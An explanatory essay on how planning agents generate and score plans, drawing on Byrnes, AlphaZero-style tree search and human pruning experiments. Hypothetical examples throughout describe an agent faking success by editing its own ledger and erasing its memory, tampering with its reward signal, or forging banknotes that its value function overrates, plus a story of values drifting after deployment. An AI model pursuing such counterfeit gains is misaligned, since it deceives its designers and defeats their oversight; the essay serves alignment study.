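# Whether a planner with a learned value function can consider plans that the value function would reject

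## The parts of a planning agent and what the question asks

A planning agent predicts the results of several possible plans before it acts. A chess program does this when it looks ahead, as does a person deciding how to get to the airport. In many artificial agents, one part produces candidate plans and another part, shaped by past experience, scores them. The agent then acts on a plan that scores well. The question is whether the first part can produce plans that would score badly, and what happens to them if it does. This matters most for plans that the agent's designers would refuse, such as faking a success. An agent that never produces such a plan usually behaves like one that produces and rejects it, but the two are safe for different reasons.

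A plan is a sequence of actions, or a description of one, that an agent can evaluate before acting. Four parts of the agent and its training affect what happens to a plan. The generator proposes plans or the next step of a plan, and in game-playing programs it is usually called the policy network. The world model predicts what a plan would lead to. The value function, which the agent learns from experience, estimates how much reward will follow from a state, a step or a whole plan. The reward function provides the signal for that learning, a number the agent receives after it acts.

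Other writers use different names for much the same parts. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines a design by LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, in which an "actor" proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module scores the prediction with a single number that the agent tries to keep low. One part of the cost module is hard-wired and measures immediate harm, such as damage to the agent. The other part, the "critic", is trained to predict what the hard-wired part will measure later. With the sign reversed, the hard-wired part is a reward function and the critic is a value function. Meta AI left open exactly how to train the critic, so the outline is better evidence of how researchers divide up the problem than of how a finished agent would behave.

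### One decision, step by step

Suppose designers train an agent to earn money by translating documents, repairing software and keeping accounts for small firms. It receives reward when a customer pays, whether by transfer or in cash. After training, the designers ask it to obtain a million dollars.

The generator proposes a few plans, such as taking on programming contracts or opening a printing shop, and perhaps some stranger ones. The world model predicts a future for each plan. The contracts might lead to three years of work and a slowly rising bank balance, and the shop to a large debt followed by steady trade. The value function scores each predicted future. The agent chooses the plan with the highest score and takes the first step of that plan, which might be just an email to a possible client.

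The agent then learns from the result. The reward function returns a number based on whether the client pays. If things went better than the value function had estimated, the agent raises its estimate for similar situations. If the world model did not predict the client's reply, the agent corrects the model. In many designs, the generator also becomes more likely to propose steps that turned out well. The cycle then starts again from the new situation. LeCun's agent, for example, carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

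An agent considers a plan when it generates and scores it, whether or not it then carries the plan out. It rejects a plan when the score is too low for it to choose the plan or develop it further. By these definitions, an agent that compares candidate plans considers some that it rejects at nearly every decision, because it can choose only one. This answers part of the question. Rejection also depends on the other candidates. A plan that scores 40 loses to one that scores 60 but beats one that scores 30, so the agent may choose a poor plan if the alternatives are worse, unless its designers have set a minimum score below which it does nothing.

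### Reward and value

The reward function responds to what has just happened, and the value function estimates what is still to come. When the agent pays the rent on a workshop it earns no reward, but if paid orders will follow, the value of its new situation is high. The last day of a contract can be the reverse, with a large payment and little to come after it. In symbols, the value of a state s is

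V(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at the steps that follow and E is the average over the ways in which things could go, given how the agent acts. (Many versions count later rewards for less.) Everything after the first reward is the value of the next state, s′, so the same thing can be written more briefly:

V(s) = E[r₁ + V(s′)]

This is a form of the Bellman equation. A value function that satisfies it in every state is correct, relative to the given reward function and the way the world works.

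The equation also shows how an agent can learn values. Suppose the agent moves from a state it scores at 50 to one it scores at 60 and receives a reward of 10. The right-hand side is now 70, so the old score looks 20 too low, and the agent raises it by a fraction of that difference, perhaps a tenth, to 52. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning. It corrects the scores of states the agent visits, but the score of a state unlike any of these is an extrapolation that experience has not yet tested.

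Steven Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) argues that in a highly capable agent of this kind the value function will differ from the summed reward. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can do.) He starts from the difference in their inputs. The value function scores concepts in the agent's world model, while the reward function takes whatever the programmers connected to it, which might be only whether somebody is pressing a button. The value function can therefore score the idea that the universe is infinite, or an operation on the agent's own reward mechanism, even if the reward function can't evaluate either. Conversely, a sensory pattern that the agent has never conceived of might trigger reward, but the agent cannot plan to bring it about.

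The value function can predict rewards correctly even though it uses different inputs from the reward function, but Byrnes gives three reasons to expect errors. First, the history of rewards is ambiguous. If the only lies penalized were the ones somebody noticed, the record fits both a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught. Second, the agent can credit the wrong cause, as people do. Byrnes retells the story of Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, took them for love, and later found that she was coming down with flu. Third, a concept can become unclear as the agent learns more. "Do what I want" is a clear goal until the agent discovers that the person has contradictory wants. Much of this argument relies on analogy with humans, and it does not establish how large the errors will be. The point about ambiguity is firmer because it applies to anything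 that learns from a finite record.

It applies to the money-earning agent, because every payment in training was real money from a real customer. "A customer has paid for work", "the balance has gone up" and "there are more banknotes in the safe" may all have predicted reward about equally well, so the value function could have come to depend on any of them.

There is also a gap between the reward function and what the designers want. Byrnes calls this the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the reward function and the value function the inner alignment problem. Which gap is responsible makes little difference to whether the agent adopts a particular plan, since either can lead the value function to give a high score to a plan that the designers would reject.

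### Two ways to fake a million dollars

The agent could respond to the request without earning anything, for example by altering its own records. Suppose it checks a ledger to find out how much money it has. It could write 1,000,000 into the ledger and delete its memory of doing so. Next week, it would see the balance and not remember faking it. This is a self-deceiving plan, a plan to alter the agent's own beliefs or measurements so that it later seems to have succeeded.

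An agent that plans as described above will normally reject this plan. The world model predicts the outcome, which, if the prediction is accurate, includes a false ledger, an agent that relies on that ledger, and an account holding perhaps two hundred dollars. The agent scores this outcome with its current value function, which ranks the plan below almost any plan that brings in money. Next week's agent would give its own situation a high score, but that score does not affect the choice the agent makes now.

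"Normally" covers two conditions. First, the world model has to give the value function a description of the world, not just a forecast of what the agent will see. If it forecasts only next week's ledger page, an honest page and a forged one look the same. Second, the value function has to track the money, not the ledger. Byrnes points out that a value function that favours the arrival of the reward signal is always consistent with the history of rewards, so training alone cannot rule it out. An agent with that value function would score tampering highly without deceiving itself, because tampering would produce what its value function tracks.

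The other way is to print banknotes. The world model can be right in every detail, including that the notes are forged, and the plan may still score well. If the value function has come to depend on stacks of dollar notes, and forged notes never appeared in training, then no correction has ever lowered the score of forged ones. The result is a counterfeit gain, an outcome that the value function scores like the intended one although the designers would not accept it. The agent might still reject the plan, for instance because the world model predicts an arrest and no further earnings, or because the learned score happens to fall when the world model marks the notes as forged. But scoring an accurate prediction with today's value function, which stops the self-deceiving plan, does not by itself stop this one.

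The cases fit into a table with the designers' standard on one side and the agent's score on the other.

| | The agent scores it high | The agent scores it low |
|---|---|---|
| **Good by the designers' standard** | Programming contracts for paying customers. The agent works as intended. | Licensing a program it has written, if training only ever paid by the task. The agent misses a sound plan. |
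| **Bad by the designers' standard** | Printing banknotes, if the value function does not mark forged notes down. The agent may carry out the plan. | Altering its own ledger. The agent considers the plan and drops it. |

When a sound plan scores low, the designers lose money, and they may never find out, because a rejected plan may leave no trace in what the agent does. When a bad plan scores low, only the computing time spent on it is lost. The dangerous case is a bad plan that scores high. The table leaves out plans that the generator never proposes, although these are by far the most numerous. If the generator had never proposed printing banknotes, the flaw in the value function would still be there but would have done no harm.

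### Three claims about a bad plan

People arguing about such agents often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that an agent can generate a bad plan, that it tends to generate such plans, and that it chooses them.

A bookkeeper can list ten ways to embezzle from her employer if an auditor asks for them. It does not follow that embezzlement comes to her mind while she is doing the payroll, and still less that she would go through with it. Similarly, someone could give the agent's generator the goal "make yourself believe that you have a million dollars" and see what comes out. A capable generator will often produce a workable plan, since opening a file and changing a number are ordinary steps. That establishes ability. To establish a tendency, one would have to give it the ordinary goal, "obtain a million dollars", many times over and count how often the ledger plan turns up.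 Choice depends on the score as well, and on what else the generator proposed:

P(chosen) = P(proposed) × P(wins, if proposed)

The claim about ability is only that the first factor can be above zero, while the claim about tendency is that this factor is not small under ordinary goals. Whether the planner chooses a plan depends on both factors.

How often an agent considers a plan can differ greatly from how often it chooses that plan. In an invented example, the ledger plan, which involves self-deception, turns up in one search out of five and never wins. The banknote plan turns up in only one search out of a thousand but wins nine times out of ten when it does, so the agent decides to forge money about once in 1,100 decisions. Someone reading the agent's deliberations would probably worry more about self-deception, even though forgery is the only one of the two that the agent ever chooses.

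### What depends on the answer

How accurate a value function has to be depends on which plans it scores. If an agent could score every possible plan and choose the highest, a single badly overrated plan could determine what it does. Its value function would therefore have to be right about all possible plans, or at least never greatly overrate one. An agent that scores only the plans its generator produces is exposed only to errors about those plans. Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is once the generator is intelligent enough to produce plans involving forgery unprompted.

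FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) draws a related distinction between a main system, which people will eventually deploy, and a helper model used to align it. FAR AI worries most about weaknesses in the helper, because they can affect the main system's alignment. A main system that is already aligned would not necessarily be dangerous, even if hostile inputs could fool it. FAR AI rates alignment schemes by whether the main system has the ability and the incentive to exploit the helper. It finds at least some risk in all the schemes it examines, though it describes the ratings as subjective. A value function is in a similar position to the helper, since it evaluates plans that come from elsewhere, and its errors do most harm when something is searching for them. The comparison is imperfect because a helper and a main system are separate models, whereas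 a generator and a value function belong to one agent and may have learned from the same rewards. It is also not obvious that one part of an agent has any incentive to exploit another.

The two standards also differ in what designers can check. Designers cannot test a value function on all possible plans, but they can draw several thousand plans from the generator, have people judge them, and compare the judgements with the agent's scores. This check goes out of date if the agent keeps learning, and Byrnes expects the generator, the world model and the value function all to do so after deployment. He imagines an AGI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, adopts the view that everything has a mind, and stops valuing human lives above those of ants. The story is speculative, but it relies on a modest mechanism, in which the scores attach to concepts in the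 world model and those concepts change. Designers who settle for the narrower standard would have to repeat the check as the agent learns and estimate what its generator will propose in situations that their sample did not cover.

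## Finding where the value estimate enters the search

Planning agents differ in when they score a plan. Some score complete plans, some score partial plans, and others use scores to decide which plans to generate. An agent can consider and reject a bad plan only if the plan exists in some form before a low score removes it. To determine whether a given agent can do this, we need to know when it applies the value function during the search. A description such as "the agent searches for plans that score well" does not specify this.

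We can compare the designs using a simple choice. The money-earning agent can buy a software licence for $10 and use it on a job that pays $50, or it can do a translation that pays $15. Counting dollars as points, the licence plan is worth −10 + 50 = 40 and the translation plan 15. The licence plan is better, but it starts with a loss.

### Scoring finished plans

The simplest planner writes out every possible plan, scores each one and takes the best. It picks the licence plan because it computes each plan's total before choosing. It also forms every bad plan in full before rejecting it for a better one. This method suits only small problems, because b options at each of d steps make bᵈ plans. Two options over eight steps make 256 plans, but thirty options, roughly what a chess player has, make about 656 billion.

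A more practical planner samples N whole plans from the generator, scores them with the value function, and takes the best. It can consider and reject a bad plan only if that plan is in the sample.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) built a planner close to this type in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*. JEPA, designed by team member LeCun, is a world model that predicts a compressed description of the next state instead of every pixel. The planner makes 2,000 variants of a draft sequence of actions by adding random changes, and the world model predicts where each variant leads. The planner scores each predicted state as the negative of the distance between its description and the goal's. The team trained the descriptions so that this distance reflects how many steps remain.

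The planner averages the variants into a new draft instead of taking the best one, with weights that rise exponentially with the score. This is a standard method in robotics. The new draft can be a plan that the agent has not scored. For example, if half of the good variants pass a pillar on the left and half pass it on the right, their average runs into the pillar.

In tests, a simulated agent had to cross a room through a door in a wall, or find its way through a maze. The best value-guided model reached the goal in 71% and 96% of trials in two versions of the room, and in 63% of the mazes. A comparable model trained without values succeeded in 55%, 89% and 54%. Destrade and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to inaccurate values, especially for states far from the goal. Training includes few pairs of a state and a distant goal, and the learning signal for them is weak.

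That weakness matters even when an agent scores finished plans, because a finished plan extends only as far as the planner looks ahead. The value function estimates the value of whatever comes after the last predicted state, and the score includes that estimate. If the planner looks one step ahead, the licence plan ends at the purchase, and the $50 affects the score only if the value function's estimate accounts for it.

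### Scores that shape the plan

In the designs above, the agent has a plan first and a score second. The order is less clear in a proposal from an online discussion about AI safety, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* One participant described an agent that samples whole histories. A history h is a complete course of events, including the agent's own actions, and the probability of drawing it is

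P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T)

where U(h) is the score of the history, T is a positive number called the temperature, and the sum runs over all possible histories h′. The agent draws one history and takes the action that occurs in it.

Suppose there are only three histories: the licence plan at 40, the translation plan at 15 and an edit to the agent's own ledger at −20. With T = 10, the agent draws them with probabilities of about 92%, 8% and 0.2%. With T = 50, the probabilities are about 52%, 32% and 16%. As T approaches zero, the agent draws the best history almost every time and so behaves like the planner that scores everything. A low score makes a history less likely to be drawn, but the formula has no step in which the agent considers the ledger plan and rejects it.

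Whether the agent considers the ledger plan depends on how it samples. If it lists every history, scores them all and then draws one, it has considered everything. Another participant objected that a real agent could not do this, because it would have to score every history before it knew the probability of any one. At best, the participant argued, it could draw from a generator tuned on past successes and then score a few results, as the sampling planner does.

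The proposer replied that there are shortcuts in special cases. Suppose the score is a sum of step scores, each of which depends only on the current state and action. In a world with six states and two options per state, there are over a million 20-step histories from any starting point. But the agent can work backwards from the end and keep a running total for each state, action and step, which takes a table of only 6 × 2 × 20 = 240 entries. The totals include the scores of bad histories, but the agent can use them to draw a good history exactly according to the formula without ever writing out a bad one. A neural network that had learned to imitate the sampler would also produce mostly good histories, with no visible rejections, though nobody could be sure how closely it followed the formula.

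The sampler also has a flaw when outcomes depend on chance. As written, the formula gives an improbable history the same weight as a likely one with the same score, so a workable version has to multiply each weight by the probability that the world model assigns to that history. Even then, the agent selects for good luck as well as for good actions. For example, suppose one job is certain to pay 10, while a bid pays 50 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 5. With T = 10 and no initial preference between the two, the sampler still chooses the bid about 85% of the time, because the winning history has such a large weight. This error is called wishful thinking. If the agent averages the score over each action's possible outcomes before taking the exponential, the bid's share falls to 38%.

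A planner can also let the scores shape a plan by changing the plan a little at a time in whatever direction raises the score. For a plan p the rule is

p ← p + η∇V(p)

Here ∇V(p) is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, and η sets the size of each change. Suppose the plan is the price that the agent quotes for a job, and the score rises up to $60 and then falls. Starting from $20, the agent raises its quote until it reaches $60, where the slope is zero. Every draft along the way is a complete plan with a score, and the agent replaces each one with the next.

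The agent considers few plans besides those its value function leads it to. If a quote of $200 would score even higher because a different sort of customer would accept it, the agent will never evaluate that quote, let alone reject it, as long as the scores in between are low. Destrade and colleagues mention this difficulty in planning by distance to the goal. The planning objective can have many local minima, where every small change makes the plan worse although a better one exists elsewhere. The rule also needs plans that can change by small amounts. The agent cannot gradually turn a translation into a licence purchase unless it describes its plans by numbers that vary smoothly. And because the value function also generates plans here, it will lead the agent towards an overrated plan close to the current draft, even if no ordinary source of proposals would have suggested that plan.

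### Scoring a plan before it is complete

Tree search builds plans step by step. The agent starts from its present situation, tries the available first steps, estimates how good each resulting state is, and extends the plans that look best. Alver and Precup (2022), in *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, distinguish two ways to get an estimate at the edge of such a tree. The agent can run a rollout, which means simulating one possible continuation in the world model and adding up the rewards to get a rough total. Or it can stop without generating the rest of the plan and use the value function's estimate for everything that would follow, which they call bootstrapping.

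Now take the choice between the licence and the translation. After the first step, the score of the licence plan is

−10 + V̂(owning the licence)

where V̂ is the agent's estimate. The correct value of owning the licence is 50, which gives 40, and the search goes on to find the job. But suppose the agent has rarely owned software and estimates the value at 5. The opening then scores −5 against 15 for the translation, and a search that extends only the better opening drops it. The $50 job never appears in any plan. The estimate doesn't have to be that poor, either. Anything below 25, half the true value, has the same effect.

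In this case the agent has considered and rejected buying a licence, but it has not considered the whole licence plan, because the search never generated the second half. An observer who saw only the record of the search might wrongly conclude that the agent had weighed the plan and found it unprofitable.

Some pruning is safe. If the agent knew that no job could pay more than $20, the licence plan could be worth at most −10 + 20 = 10, and the agent could drop it without loss. Classic game-playing algorithms use guarantees of this kind. Without such a limit, the agent relies on an estimate and may cut off the best plan. Many modern game programs reduce this risk by visiting a weak branch less often instead of discarding it, so a longer search may still complete the plan.

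The same arithmetic applies to plans that the designers would refuse. Suppose the licence is replaced by a $10 printing press, and the job by a pile of forged notes that the value function would wrongly score at 50. If the search underestimates what the press is good for, it drops the purchase, and the agent appears to have rejected forgery when it has only rejected buying a press. With a better estimate of how its value function will score the notes, or more time to search, the agent would find the whole plan and choose it. An improvement that makes the agent better at ordinary business can therefore expose a flaw that weak planning had hidden.

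Tree search is more likely to work out a bad plan in full if the plan's first steps score well. For example, if a plan gains 20 at once and loses 100 later, the early gain leads the search to keep extending the plan until it reaches the loss.

### Scoring before the moment of decision

Some agents do not use a value function when they act. In actor–critic training, a critic scores what the actor does, and the training process uses those scores to adjust the actor. The designers can then remove the critic and run the actor alone. Given a situation, the actor outputs an action, or probabilities for several actions, and the agent takes one. No separate part scores plans, so the program has no step where the agent could reject one. If such an agent buys the licence, that is because similar purchases turned out well in training. Its network may still have learned to compare options internally,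 but we can't tell from the program's layout whether it has.

An agent can also consider plans between decisions, which Alver and Precup call background planning, as opposed to decision-time planning. The agent picks a state and an action, uses the world model to predict the reward and the next state, and updates its value function as if this had really happened. When it has to act, it looks up the values of the available actions and takes the one with the highest value.

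Suppose that during one of these sessions the agent imagines editing its ledger, predicts a poor result, and lowers its value estimate for the edit. At the next real decision, the agent may just look up this low value without predicting anything. Someone who monitored only the decisions would miss that the agent had considered the edit earlier. By contrast, the decision-time methods that Alver and Precup study use imagined results only to choose an action, so rejecting a plan does not change the value function.

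Alver and Precup argue that this makes background planning more fragile when neural networks represent the values. An inaccurate early world model produces false experience, which can do lasting damage to the value function. In their comparison, modern decision-time methods performed as well as or better than background methods. They expect no difference for simple methods that store values in a table. A designer who wants to know what such an agent has rejected would have to record its imagined experience as well as its decisions.

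### One thought at a time

Byrnes has proposed a model of motivation in the human brain that fits none of these designs exactly. A Thought Generator, which corresponds roughly to the cortex, settles on a single thought, such as a plan, a memory or a tune. Perhaps hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors then score it. Each has learned to predict one signal, for instance whether the person is about to taste something sweet. Their predictions go to the Steering Subsystem, which consists of older parts of the brain whose workings are mostly innate. This subsystem combines the predictions with information about pain, hunger and so on, and returns an overall evaluation, good or bad, which Byrnes calls valence.

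A thought with a good value estimate persists and can lead to action or further thoughts; otherwise, the brain discards it and the generator produces another. People therefore compare many of their options in sequence. For example, someone who plans to go to the gym might think of going to a café instead, find that less appealing, and return to the gym plan. Byrnes argues that the brain has to consider complicated thoughts one at a time, because two of them would need different patterns of activity in the same neurons.

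A person with such a brain routinely considers thoughts and rejects them. A thought can be anything from a single step to the outline of a whole plan, so whether a plan survives depends on how it first comes to mind. The person may reject the bare idea of spending $10 on a software licence, but will probably keep the thought "Take the $50 job, for which I need the licence", because it combines the cost with the gain.

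A planner can also accept a plan it first rejected if it thinks about the plan differently. Byrnes gives the example of someone who feels sick and has to order a cake for the following week. The thought of ordering it is unpleasant because ordering leads to eating. But the person may then think of being sensible and planning ahead, which gets a higher value estimate and leads to the same phone call.

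Another difference from the artificial designs is that the Steering Subsystem can override the learned value function, which here is the assessor that estimates the valence itself. For example, an animal may have learned that a very salty taste is bad. When it is short of salt, its innate circuits respond to the prediction of salt and override the learned estimate, so the animal carries out a plan that its learned value function would have rejected.

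Byrnes presents all this as his opinion, not as settled neuroscience, and he relies largely on introspection for the comparison of successive thoughts. Recordings from rats give some indirect support. *Hippocampal representations of alternative possibilities are flexibly generated to meet cognitive demands* (2026) examined activity in the hippocampus, a region that represents places, while rats searched for food in a complex environment where the chances of reward kept changing. The rats' brains represented paths they were not on, in proportion to the current relative value of those paths, and this activity predicted what the rats did next. Value thus seems to affect which options a rat represents, as well as which it picks. But more distant alternatives appeared mostly when the rats were updating their values, so a rat that represents a path is not necessarily deciding whether to take it.

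### What people leave out

Experiments on human planning show that people stop working out a plan when its beginning looks bad, and that some options never occur to them.

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied the first in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*. Their 46 volunteers moved between six boxes. Each box had two keys that led to different boxes, and each move won or lost a fixed sum. Most moves won or lost 20 pence, some won 140, and some lost a larger amount, which was 70 pence for 15 of the volunteers, 100 for 16 and 140 for 15. After learning the layout thoroughly, the volunteers had to make between two and eight moves from a random starting box and earn as much as possible, so they had between 4 and 256 sequences to choose from. On half of the trials, they had to enter the last two to four moves together, without seeing any results in between.

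The large losses often led to the large gain. In the 140 group, people could avoid these losses without getting a worse result, since an equally good route always existed. In the other two groups, avoiding them could worsen the result, most of all in the 70 group. If people decided sensibly when to stop thinking, the 70 group should have planned beyond the loss more readily.

Huys and colleagues fitted a series of models to the choices. In the pruning model, a person who imagines a move counts its immediate result r and then carries on with probability 1 − γ. If they stop, everything further along counts as zero:

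value of a move = r + (1 − γ) × best value from the next box

The model has one stopping probability for moves with a large loss and another for all other moves. People were more likely to stop after large losses in 14 of 15 cases in the 70 group, 12 of 16 in the 100 group and 14 of 15 in the 140 group. This tendency did not differ detectably between the groups, although it cost money in only some of them. A model that searched the whole tree matched 77% of choices. The best model, which added pruning and a general attraction to boxes that had been rewarding, matched 91%.

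Stopping can make a good plan look worse than doing nothing. A plan that loses 70 and then gains 140 is worth 70 in all. If the probability of stopping after the loss is 0.6, the plan appears to be worth −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14.

Another possibility is that people imagine the whole sequence but dislike losses more than they like gains. If a loss of 100 felt like 240, then following it with a gain of 140 would seem as bad as losing 100 does to someone who weighs losses and gains equally but misses the gain. Huys and colleagues tested this by letting the models give each sum its own weight. Large losses weighed only about 1.4 times as much as equal gains, and the models still needed pruning to account for the choices. This is fairly good evidence that people often left the later gain out of the calculation, though it is inferred from the keys they pressed, since nobody observed their thoughts.

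Two details complicate the comparison with tree search. People accepted a large loss at the start of a three-move sequence but avoided the same three moves at the end of a five-move sequence. They stopped probabilistically, and the effects of stopping varied with depth. Huys and colleagues also tried a model in which people replaced the unexplored part of a sequence with a learned estimate of its value, as a bootstrapping program does. This model fitted no better after accounting for its complexity. At least in this task, people seem to have stopped and valued the rest of the sequence at zero.

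Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) replicated the pruning result in *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*. They gave the task to 30 people with depression and 31 without, and both groups pruned after large losses, with a stopping probability of about 0.6. In the earlier experiment, healthy volunteers with slightly higher depression scores had pruned more, but Faulkner and colleagues found no link between pruning and depression.

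The later study is a limited replication because the two teams overlap and it used only the loss of 140, so it did not retest whether people prune when pruning costs them money. The weights also differed greatly between the studies. In the later one, the large gain counted about three times as much as the large loss, the opposite of loss aversion, and Faulkner and colleagues warn that the task makes it hard to separate pruning from a taste for risk.

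People may stop searching a branch because it is improbable, as well as because it contains a loss. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, 57 younger and 50 older adults planned three steps ahead in a task where actions had uncertain results. They tended to ignore the less probable branches, which in that task saved a good deal of effort with little loss in performance. A planner with this habit could choose a plan without having considered an unlikely disaster that it might lead to.

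Other options never enter the search. *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 3,972 US residents on how a few candidates come to mind from many possibilities. The experiments found that people generate candidates using cached values, which are stored records of how good each option has generally been and take little effort to use. People then choose among those candidates by working out which is best in the present situation.

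Someone cooking for a vegetarian guest might first think of roast chicken, because it has usually been a success, and then reject it. They might never think of a lentil dish that would have been ideal. In this account, one value estimate helps generate the options and another judges them, and the two can disagree. This is perhaps the clearest way in which a planner can consider a plan that it would reject. The plan is generated because it worked in the past, then rejected because it doesn't suit the present situation. An artificial agent can have the same split if its generator learned from old rewards and its value function takes the new situation into account.

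### The designs side by side

In the table, "reject" includes dropping the opening of a plan before the rest exists.

| Design | When scoring happens | What the agent can consider and then reject |
|---|---|---|
| Score every plan and take the best | After each plan is complete | Any possible plan |
| Sample histories with probability proportional to exp(U/T) | Before or during the draw, since the scores set the odds | Every history, if the agent lists them all; with a shortcut, no individual history, because bad ones merely become rare |
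| Draw N whole plans, then score them | After each plan is complete, up to the planning horizon | Any plan in the sample |
| Tree search | After each step | Openings of plans, and whole plans whose openings scored well enough |
| Gradient ascent on the plan | At every revision | Earlier drafts of the same plan |
| Actor without its critic | During training only | Nothing by way of a separate scorer, though the network may compare options internally |
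| Background planning | Mostly between decisions, on imagined experience | Imagined actions beforehand; single next actions at the moment of choice |
| Byrnes's model of the brain | After each thought | Any thought that comes to mind, whether a single step or the outline of a plan |

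## Calculating which plans the generator can reach

Suppose training is over, so the generator no longer changes. In a given situation, it then gives every plan or step a fixed probability, called the prior, and the search has a fixed budget. If the planner draws whole plans, the prior and the budget are enough to calculate which plans appear in the search. Tree search also requires the value function's scores.

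### Drawing whole plans

Let p be the prior of a plan. One draw misses the plan with probability 1 − p, and N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that the agent considers the plan is therefore

P(considered) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If the generator's probability p of proposing a plan is 1 in 10,000, an agent that draws 256 plans has about a 2.5% chance of considering it. With 10,000 draws the chance is 63%, and it takes about 30,000 to reach 95%. As a rough guide, an agent that draws N plans is likely to consider a given plan if p is at least 1/N.

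The formula applies to a single decision. An agent that draws 256 plans for each of 1,000 decisions a day makes 256,000 draws, so the same plan will come up about 26 times a day. Its designers can't treat the plan as out of reach just because it is rare in any one search.

The probability p also depends on how much of the plan is left to generate. If the generator builds a plan step by step, the plan's prior is the product of the priors of its steps, each given the steps before it. Suppose the money-earning agent opens its ledger with probability 0.05, then changes the balance with probability 0.01, then deletes its memory of the change with probability 0.02. The whole plan has a prior of 1 in 100,000, although each step has a probability of at least 1 in 100. But if the agent has already opened the ledger and changed a balance for honest reasons, the probability of the last step is 1 in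 50. An agent that plans again after every action can therefore generate the end of a plan that it would almost never have generated in full at the start.

The priors of a plan's variants also add up. If the generator gives each of 200 ways to forge money a prior of 1 in 2 million, the chance that a draw contains one of them is 1 in 10,000. A designer who looks up the prior of one exact plan will underestimate how often the agent considers plans of that kind.

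An average prior can also overstate how often the generator will reach a plan. Suppose the generator proposes forgery with probability 1 in 100 in one situation out of a hundred, and never in the rest. The average is again 1 in 10,000. If that probability held in every situation, 10,000 draws in each would produce forgery in 63% of them. Here they produce it in only 1%, and more draws won't raise that figure because the prior is zero in all the other situations.

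### Which steps a tree search tries

A tree search uses the scores it has found so far to choose where to look next, so it does not draw its steps independently. The best-known rule for making this choice comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing chess, shogi and Go.

AlphaZero runs a number of simulations before each move. A simulation starts at the present position and follows one line of moves down the tree until it gets to a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The value function scores that position, and the search includes the score in the running average of every move along the line. At each position on the way down, the search takes the move a with the highest total of

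Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average score so far after move a, P(a) is the move's prior, N is the number of times the search has chosen a move at this position, n(a) is how many of those times it chose a, and c is a constant that the designers set. The second part is a bonus for moves with a high prior or few visits.

If c = 1.5 and a position has had 1,600 simulations, √N is 40. An untried move with a prior of 0.0001 then gets a bonus of 1.5 × 0.0001 × 40 = 0.006, while a favourite with a prior of 0.5 and 1,000 visits gets 1.5 × 0.5 × 40 / 1,001, or about 0.030. The search will try the untried move next only if that move's Q is more than 0.024 above the favourite's.

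But the rare move has no Q yet, because Q is an average over visits and the move has had none. The designers have to supply a default, and the rule makes this choice surprisingly important. Suppose scores run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, with 0 for an even game. The table shows roughly when the search first tries the rare move.

| Default score of an untried move | If the favourite scores +0.3 | If the favourite scores −0.3 |
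|---|---|---|
| 0, an even game | After about 4 million simulations | Early in the search |
| Same as the favourite | When the favourite has about 5,000 visits | When the favourite has about 5,000 visits |
| −1, a certain loss | After about 75 million simulations | After about 22 million simulations |

With a default of 0, a program considers nearly every move when it is losing but hardly any beyond its usual ones when it is winning, even though its generator is the same. The generator alone therefore isn't enough to tell which plans an agent will consider. If the money-earning agent searched this way, it might never try the printing press while business was good, then try it within seconds when every ordinary plan scored badly.

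Designers can also widen the search by mixing noise into the generator's priors at the root of the tree, the position where the agent has to move. The noise is a set of random shares that add up to one. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* that this lets the search occasionally reassess low-prior moves. If the noise makes up a quarter of the mixture and gives the rare move a share of 0.02, the move's prior rises from 0.0001 to about 0.005. Its bonus at 1,600 simulations rises from 0.006 to 0.30, ten times the favourite's. With a default equal to the favourite's score, the search would have tried the move long before that many simulations.

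The noise helps only with the first step of a plan, so it doesn't make a plan easier to reach if the unlikely step comes third. If the designers add noise only during training, the agent will be able to reach more plans in training than afterwards.

### What the prior does once a step has a score

The selection rule began as a piece of handiwork, which designers adjusted until it played well. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. Let y(a) be the share of the visits that goes to move a. The search behaves much as if it were choosing the shares to maximise

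Σ y(a)Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first term is the average score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the shares depart from the priors and is zero when the two are the same. The weight λ equals c√N / (A + N), where A is the number of available moves, so it shrinks as the search goes on. The search therefore stays close to the priors at first and relies more and more on the scores. The exact solution is

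y(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q(a))

with α set so that the shares add up to one. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) gives a simple reading of this solution: it is the division of visits at which every move has the same total under the selection rule.

Suppose there are 30 moves, c is 1.5, and every move scores 0.3 except one, which has a prior of 0.0001 and scores 0.9. After 1,600 simulations, λ is about 0.037, and the formula's exact solution gives that move 94% of the visits. Even at 50 simulations, it would get 78%. So a tiny prior offers little protection against a high-scoring move unless it keeps the search from evaluating that move.

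The actual search lags behind the exact solution. Grill and colleagues point out that after the search finds a promising move, it may need many more simulations before the visit counts reflect it, and that some moves need a large budget before the search tries them even once. Training moves the priors towards the visit counts, so the planner cannot learn much about a move that no search has visited.

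To see how much this mattered, the team put the exact solution into a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own world model. They compared this version with the unchanged program on the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has at most 18 actions. With 5 simulations per step, the changed program learned faster and ended with a much higher score. With about 24 or more, the two programs reached similar scores.

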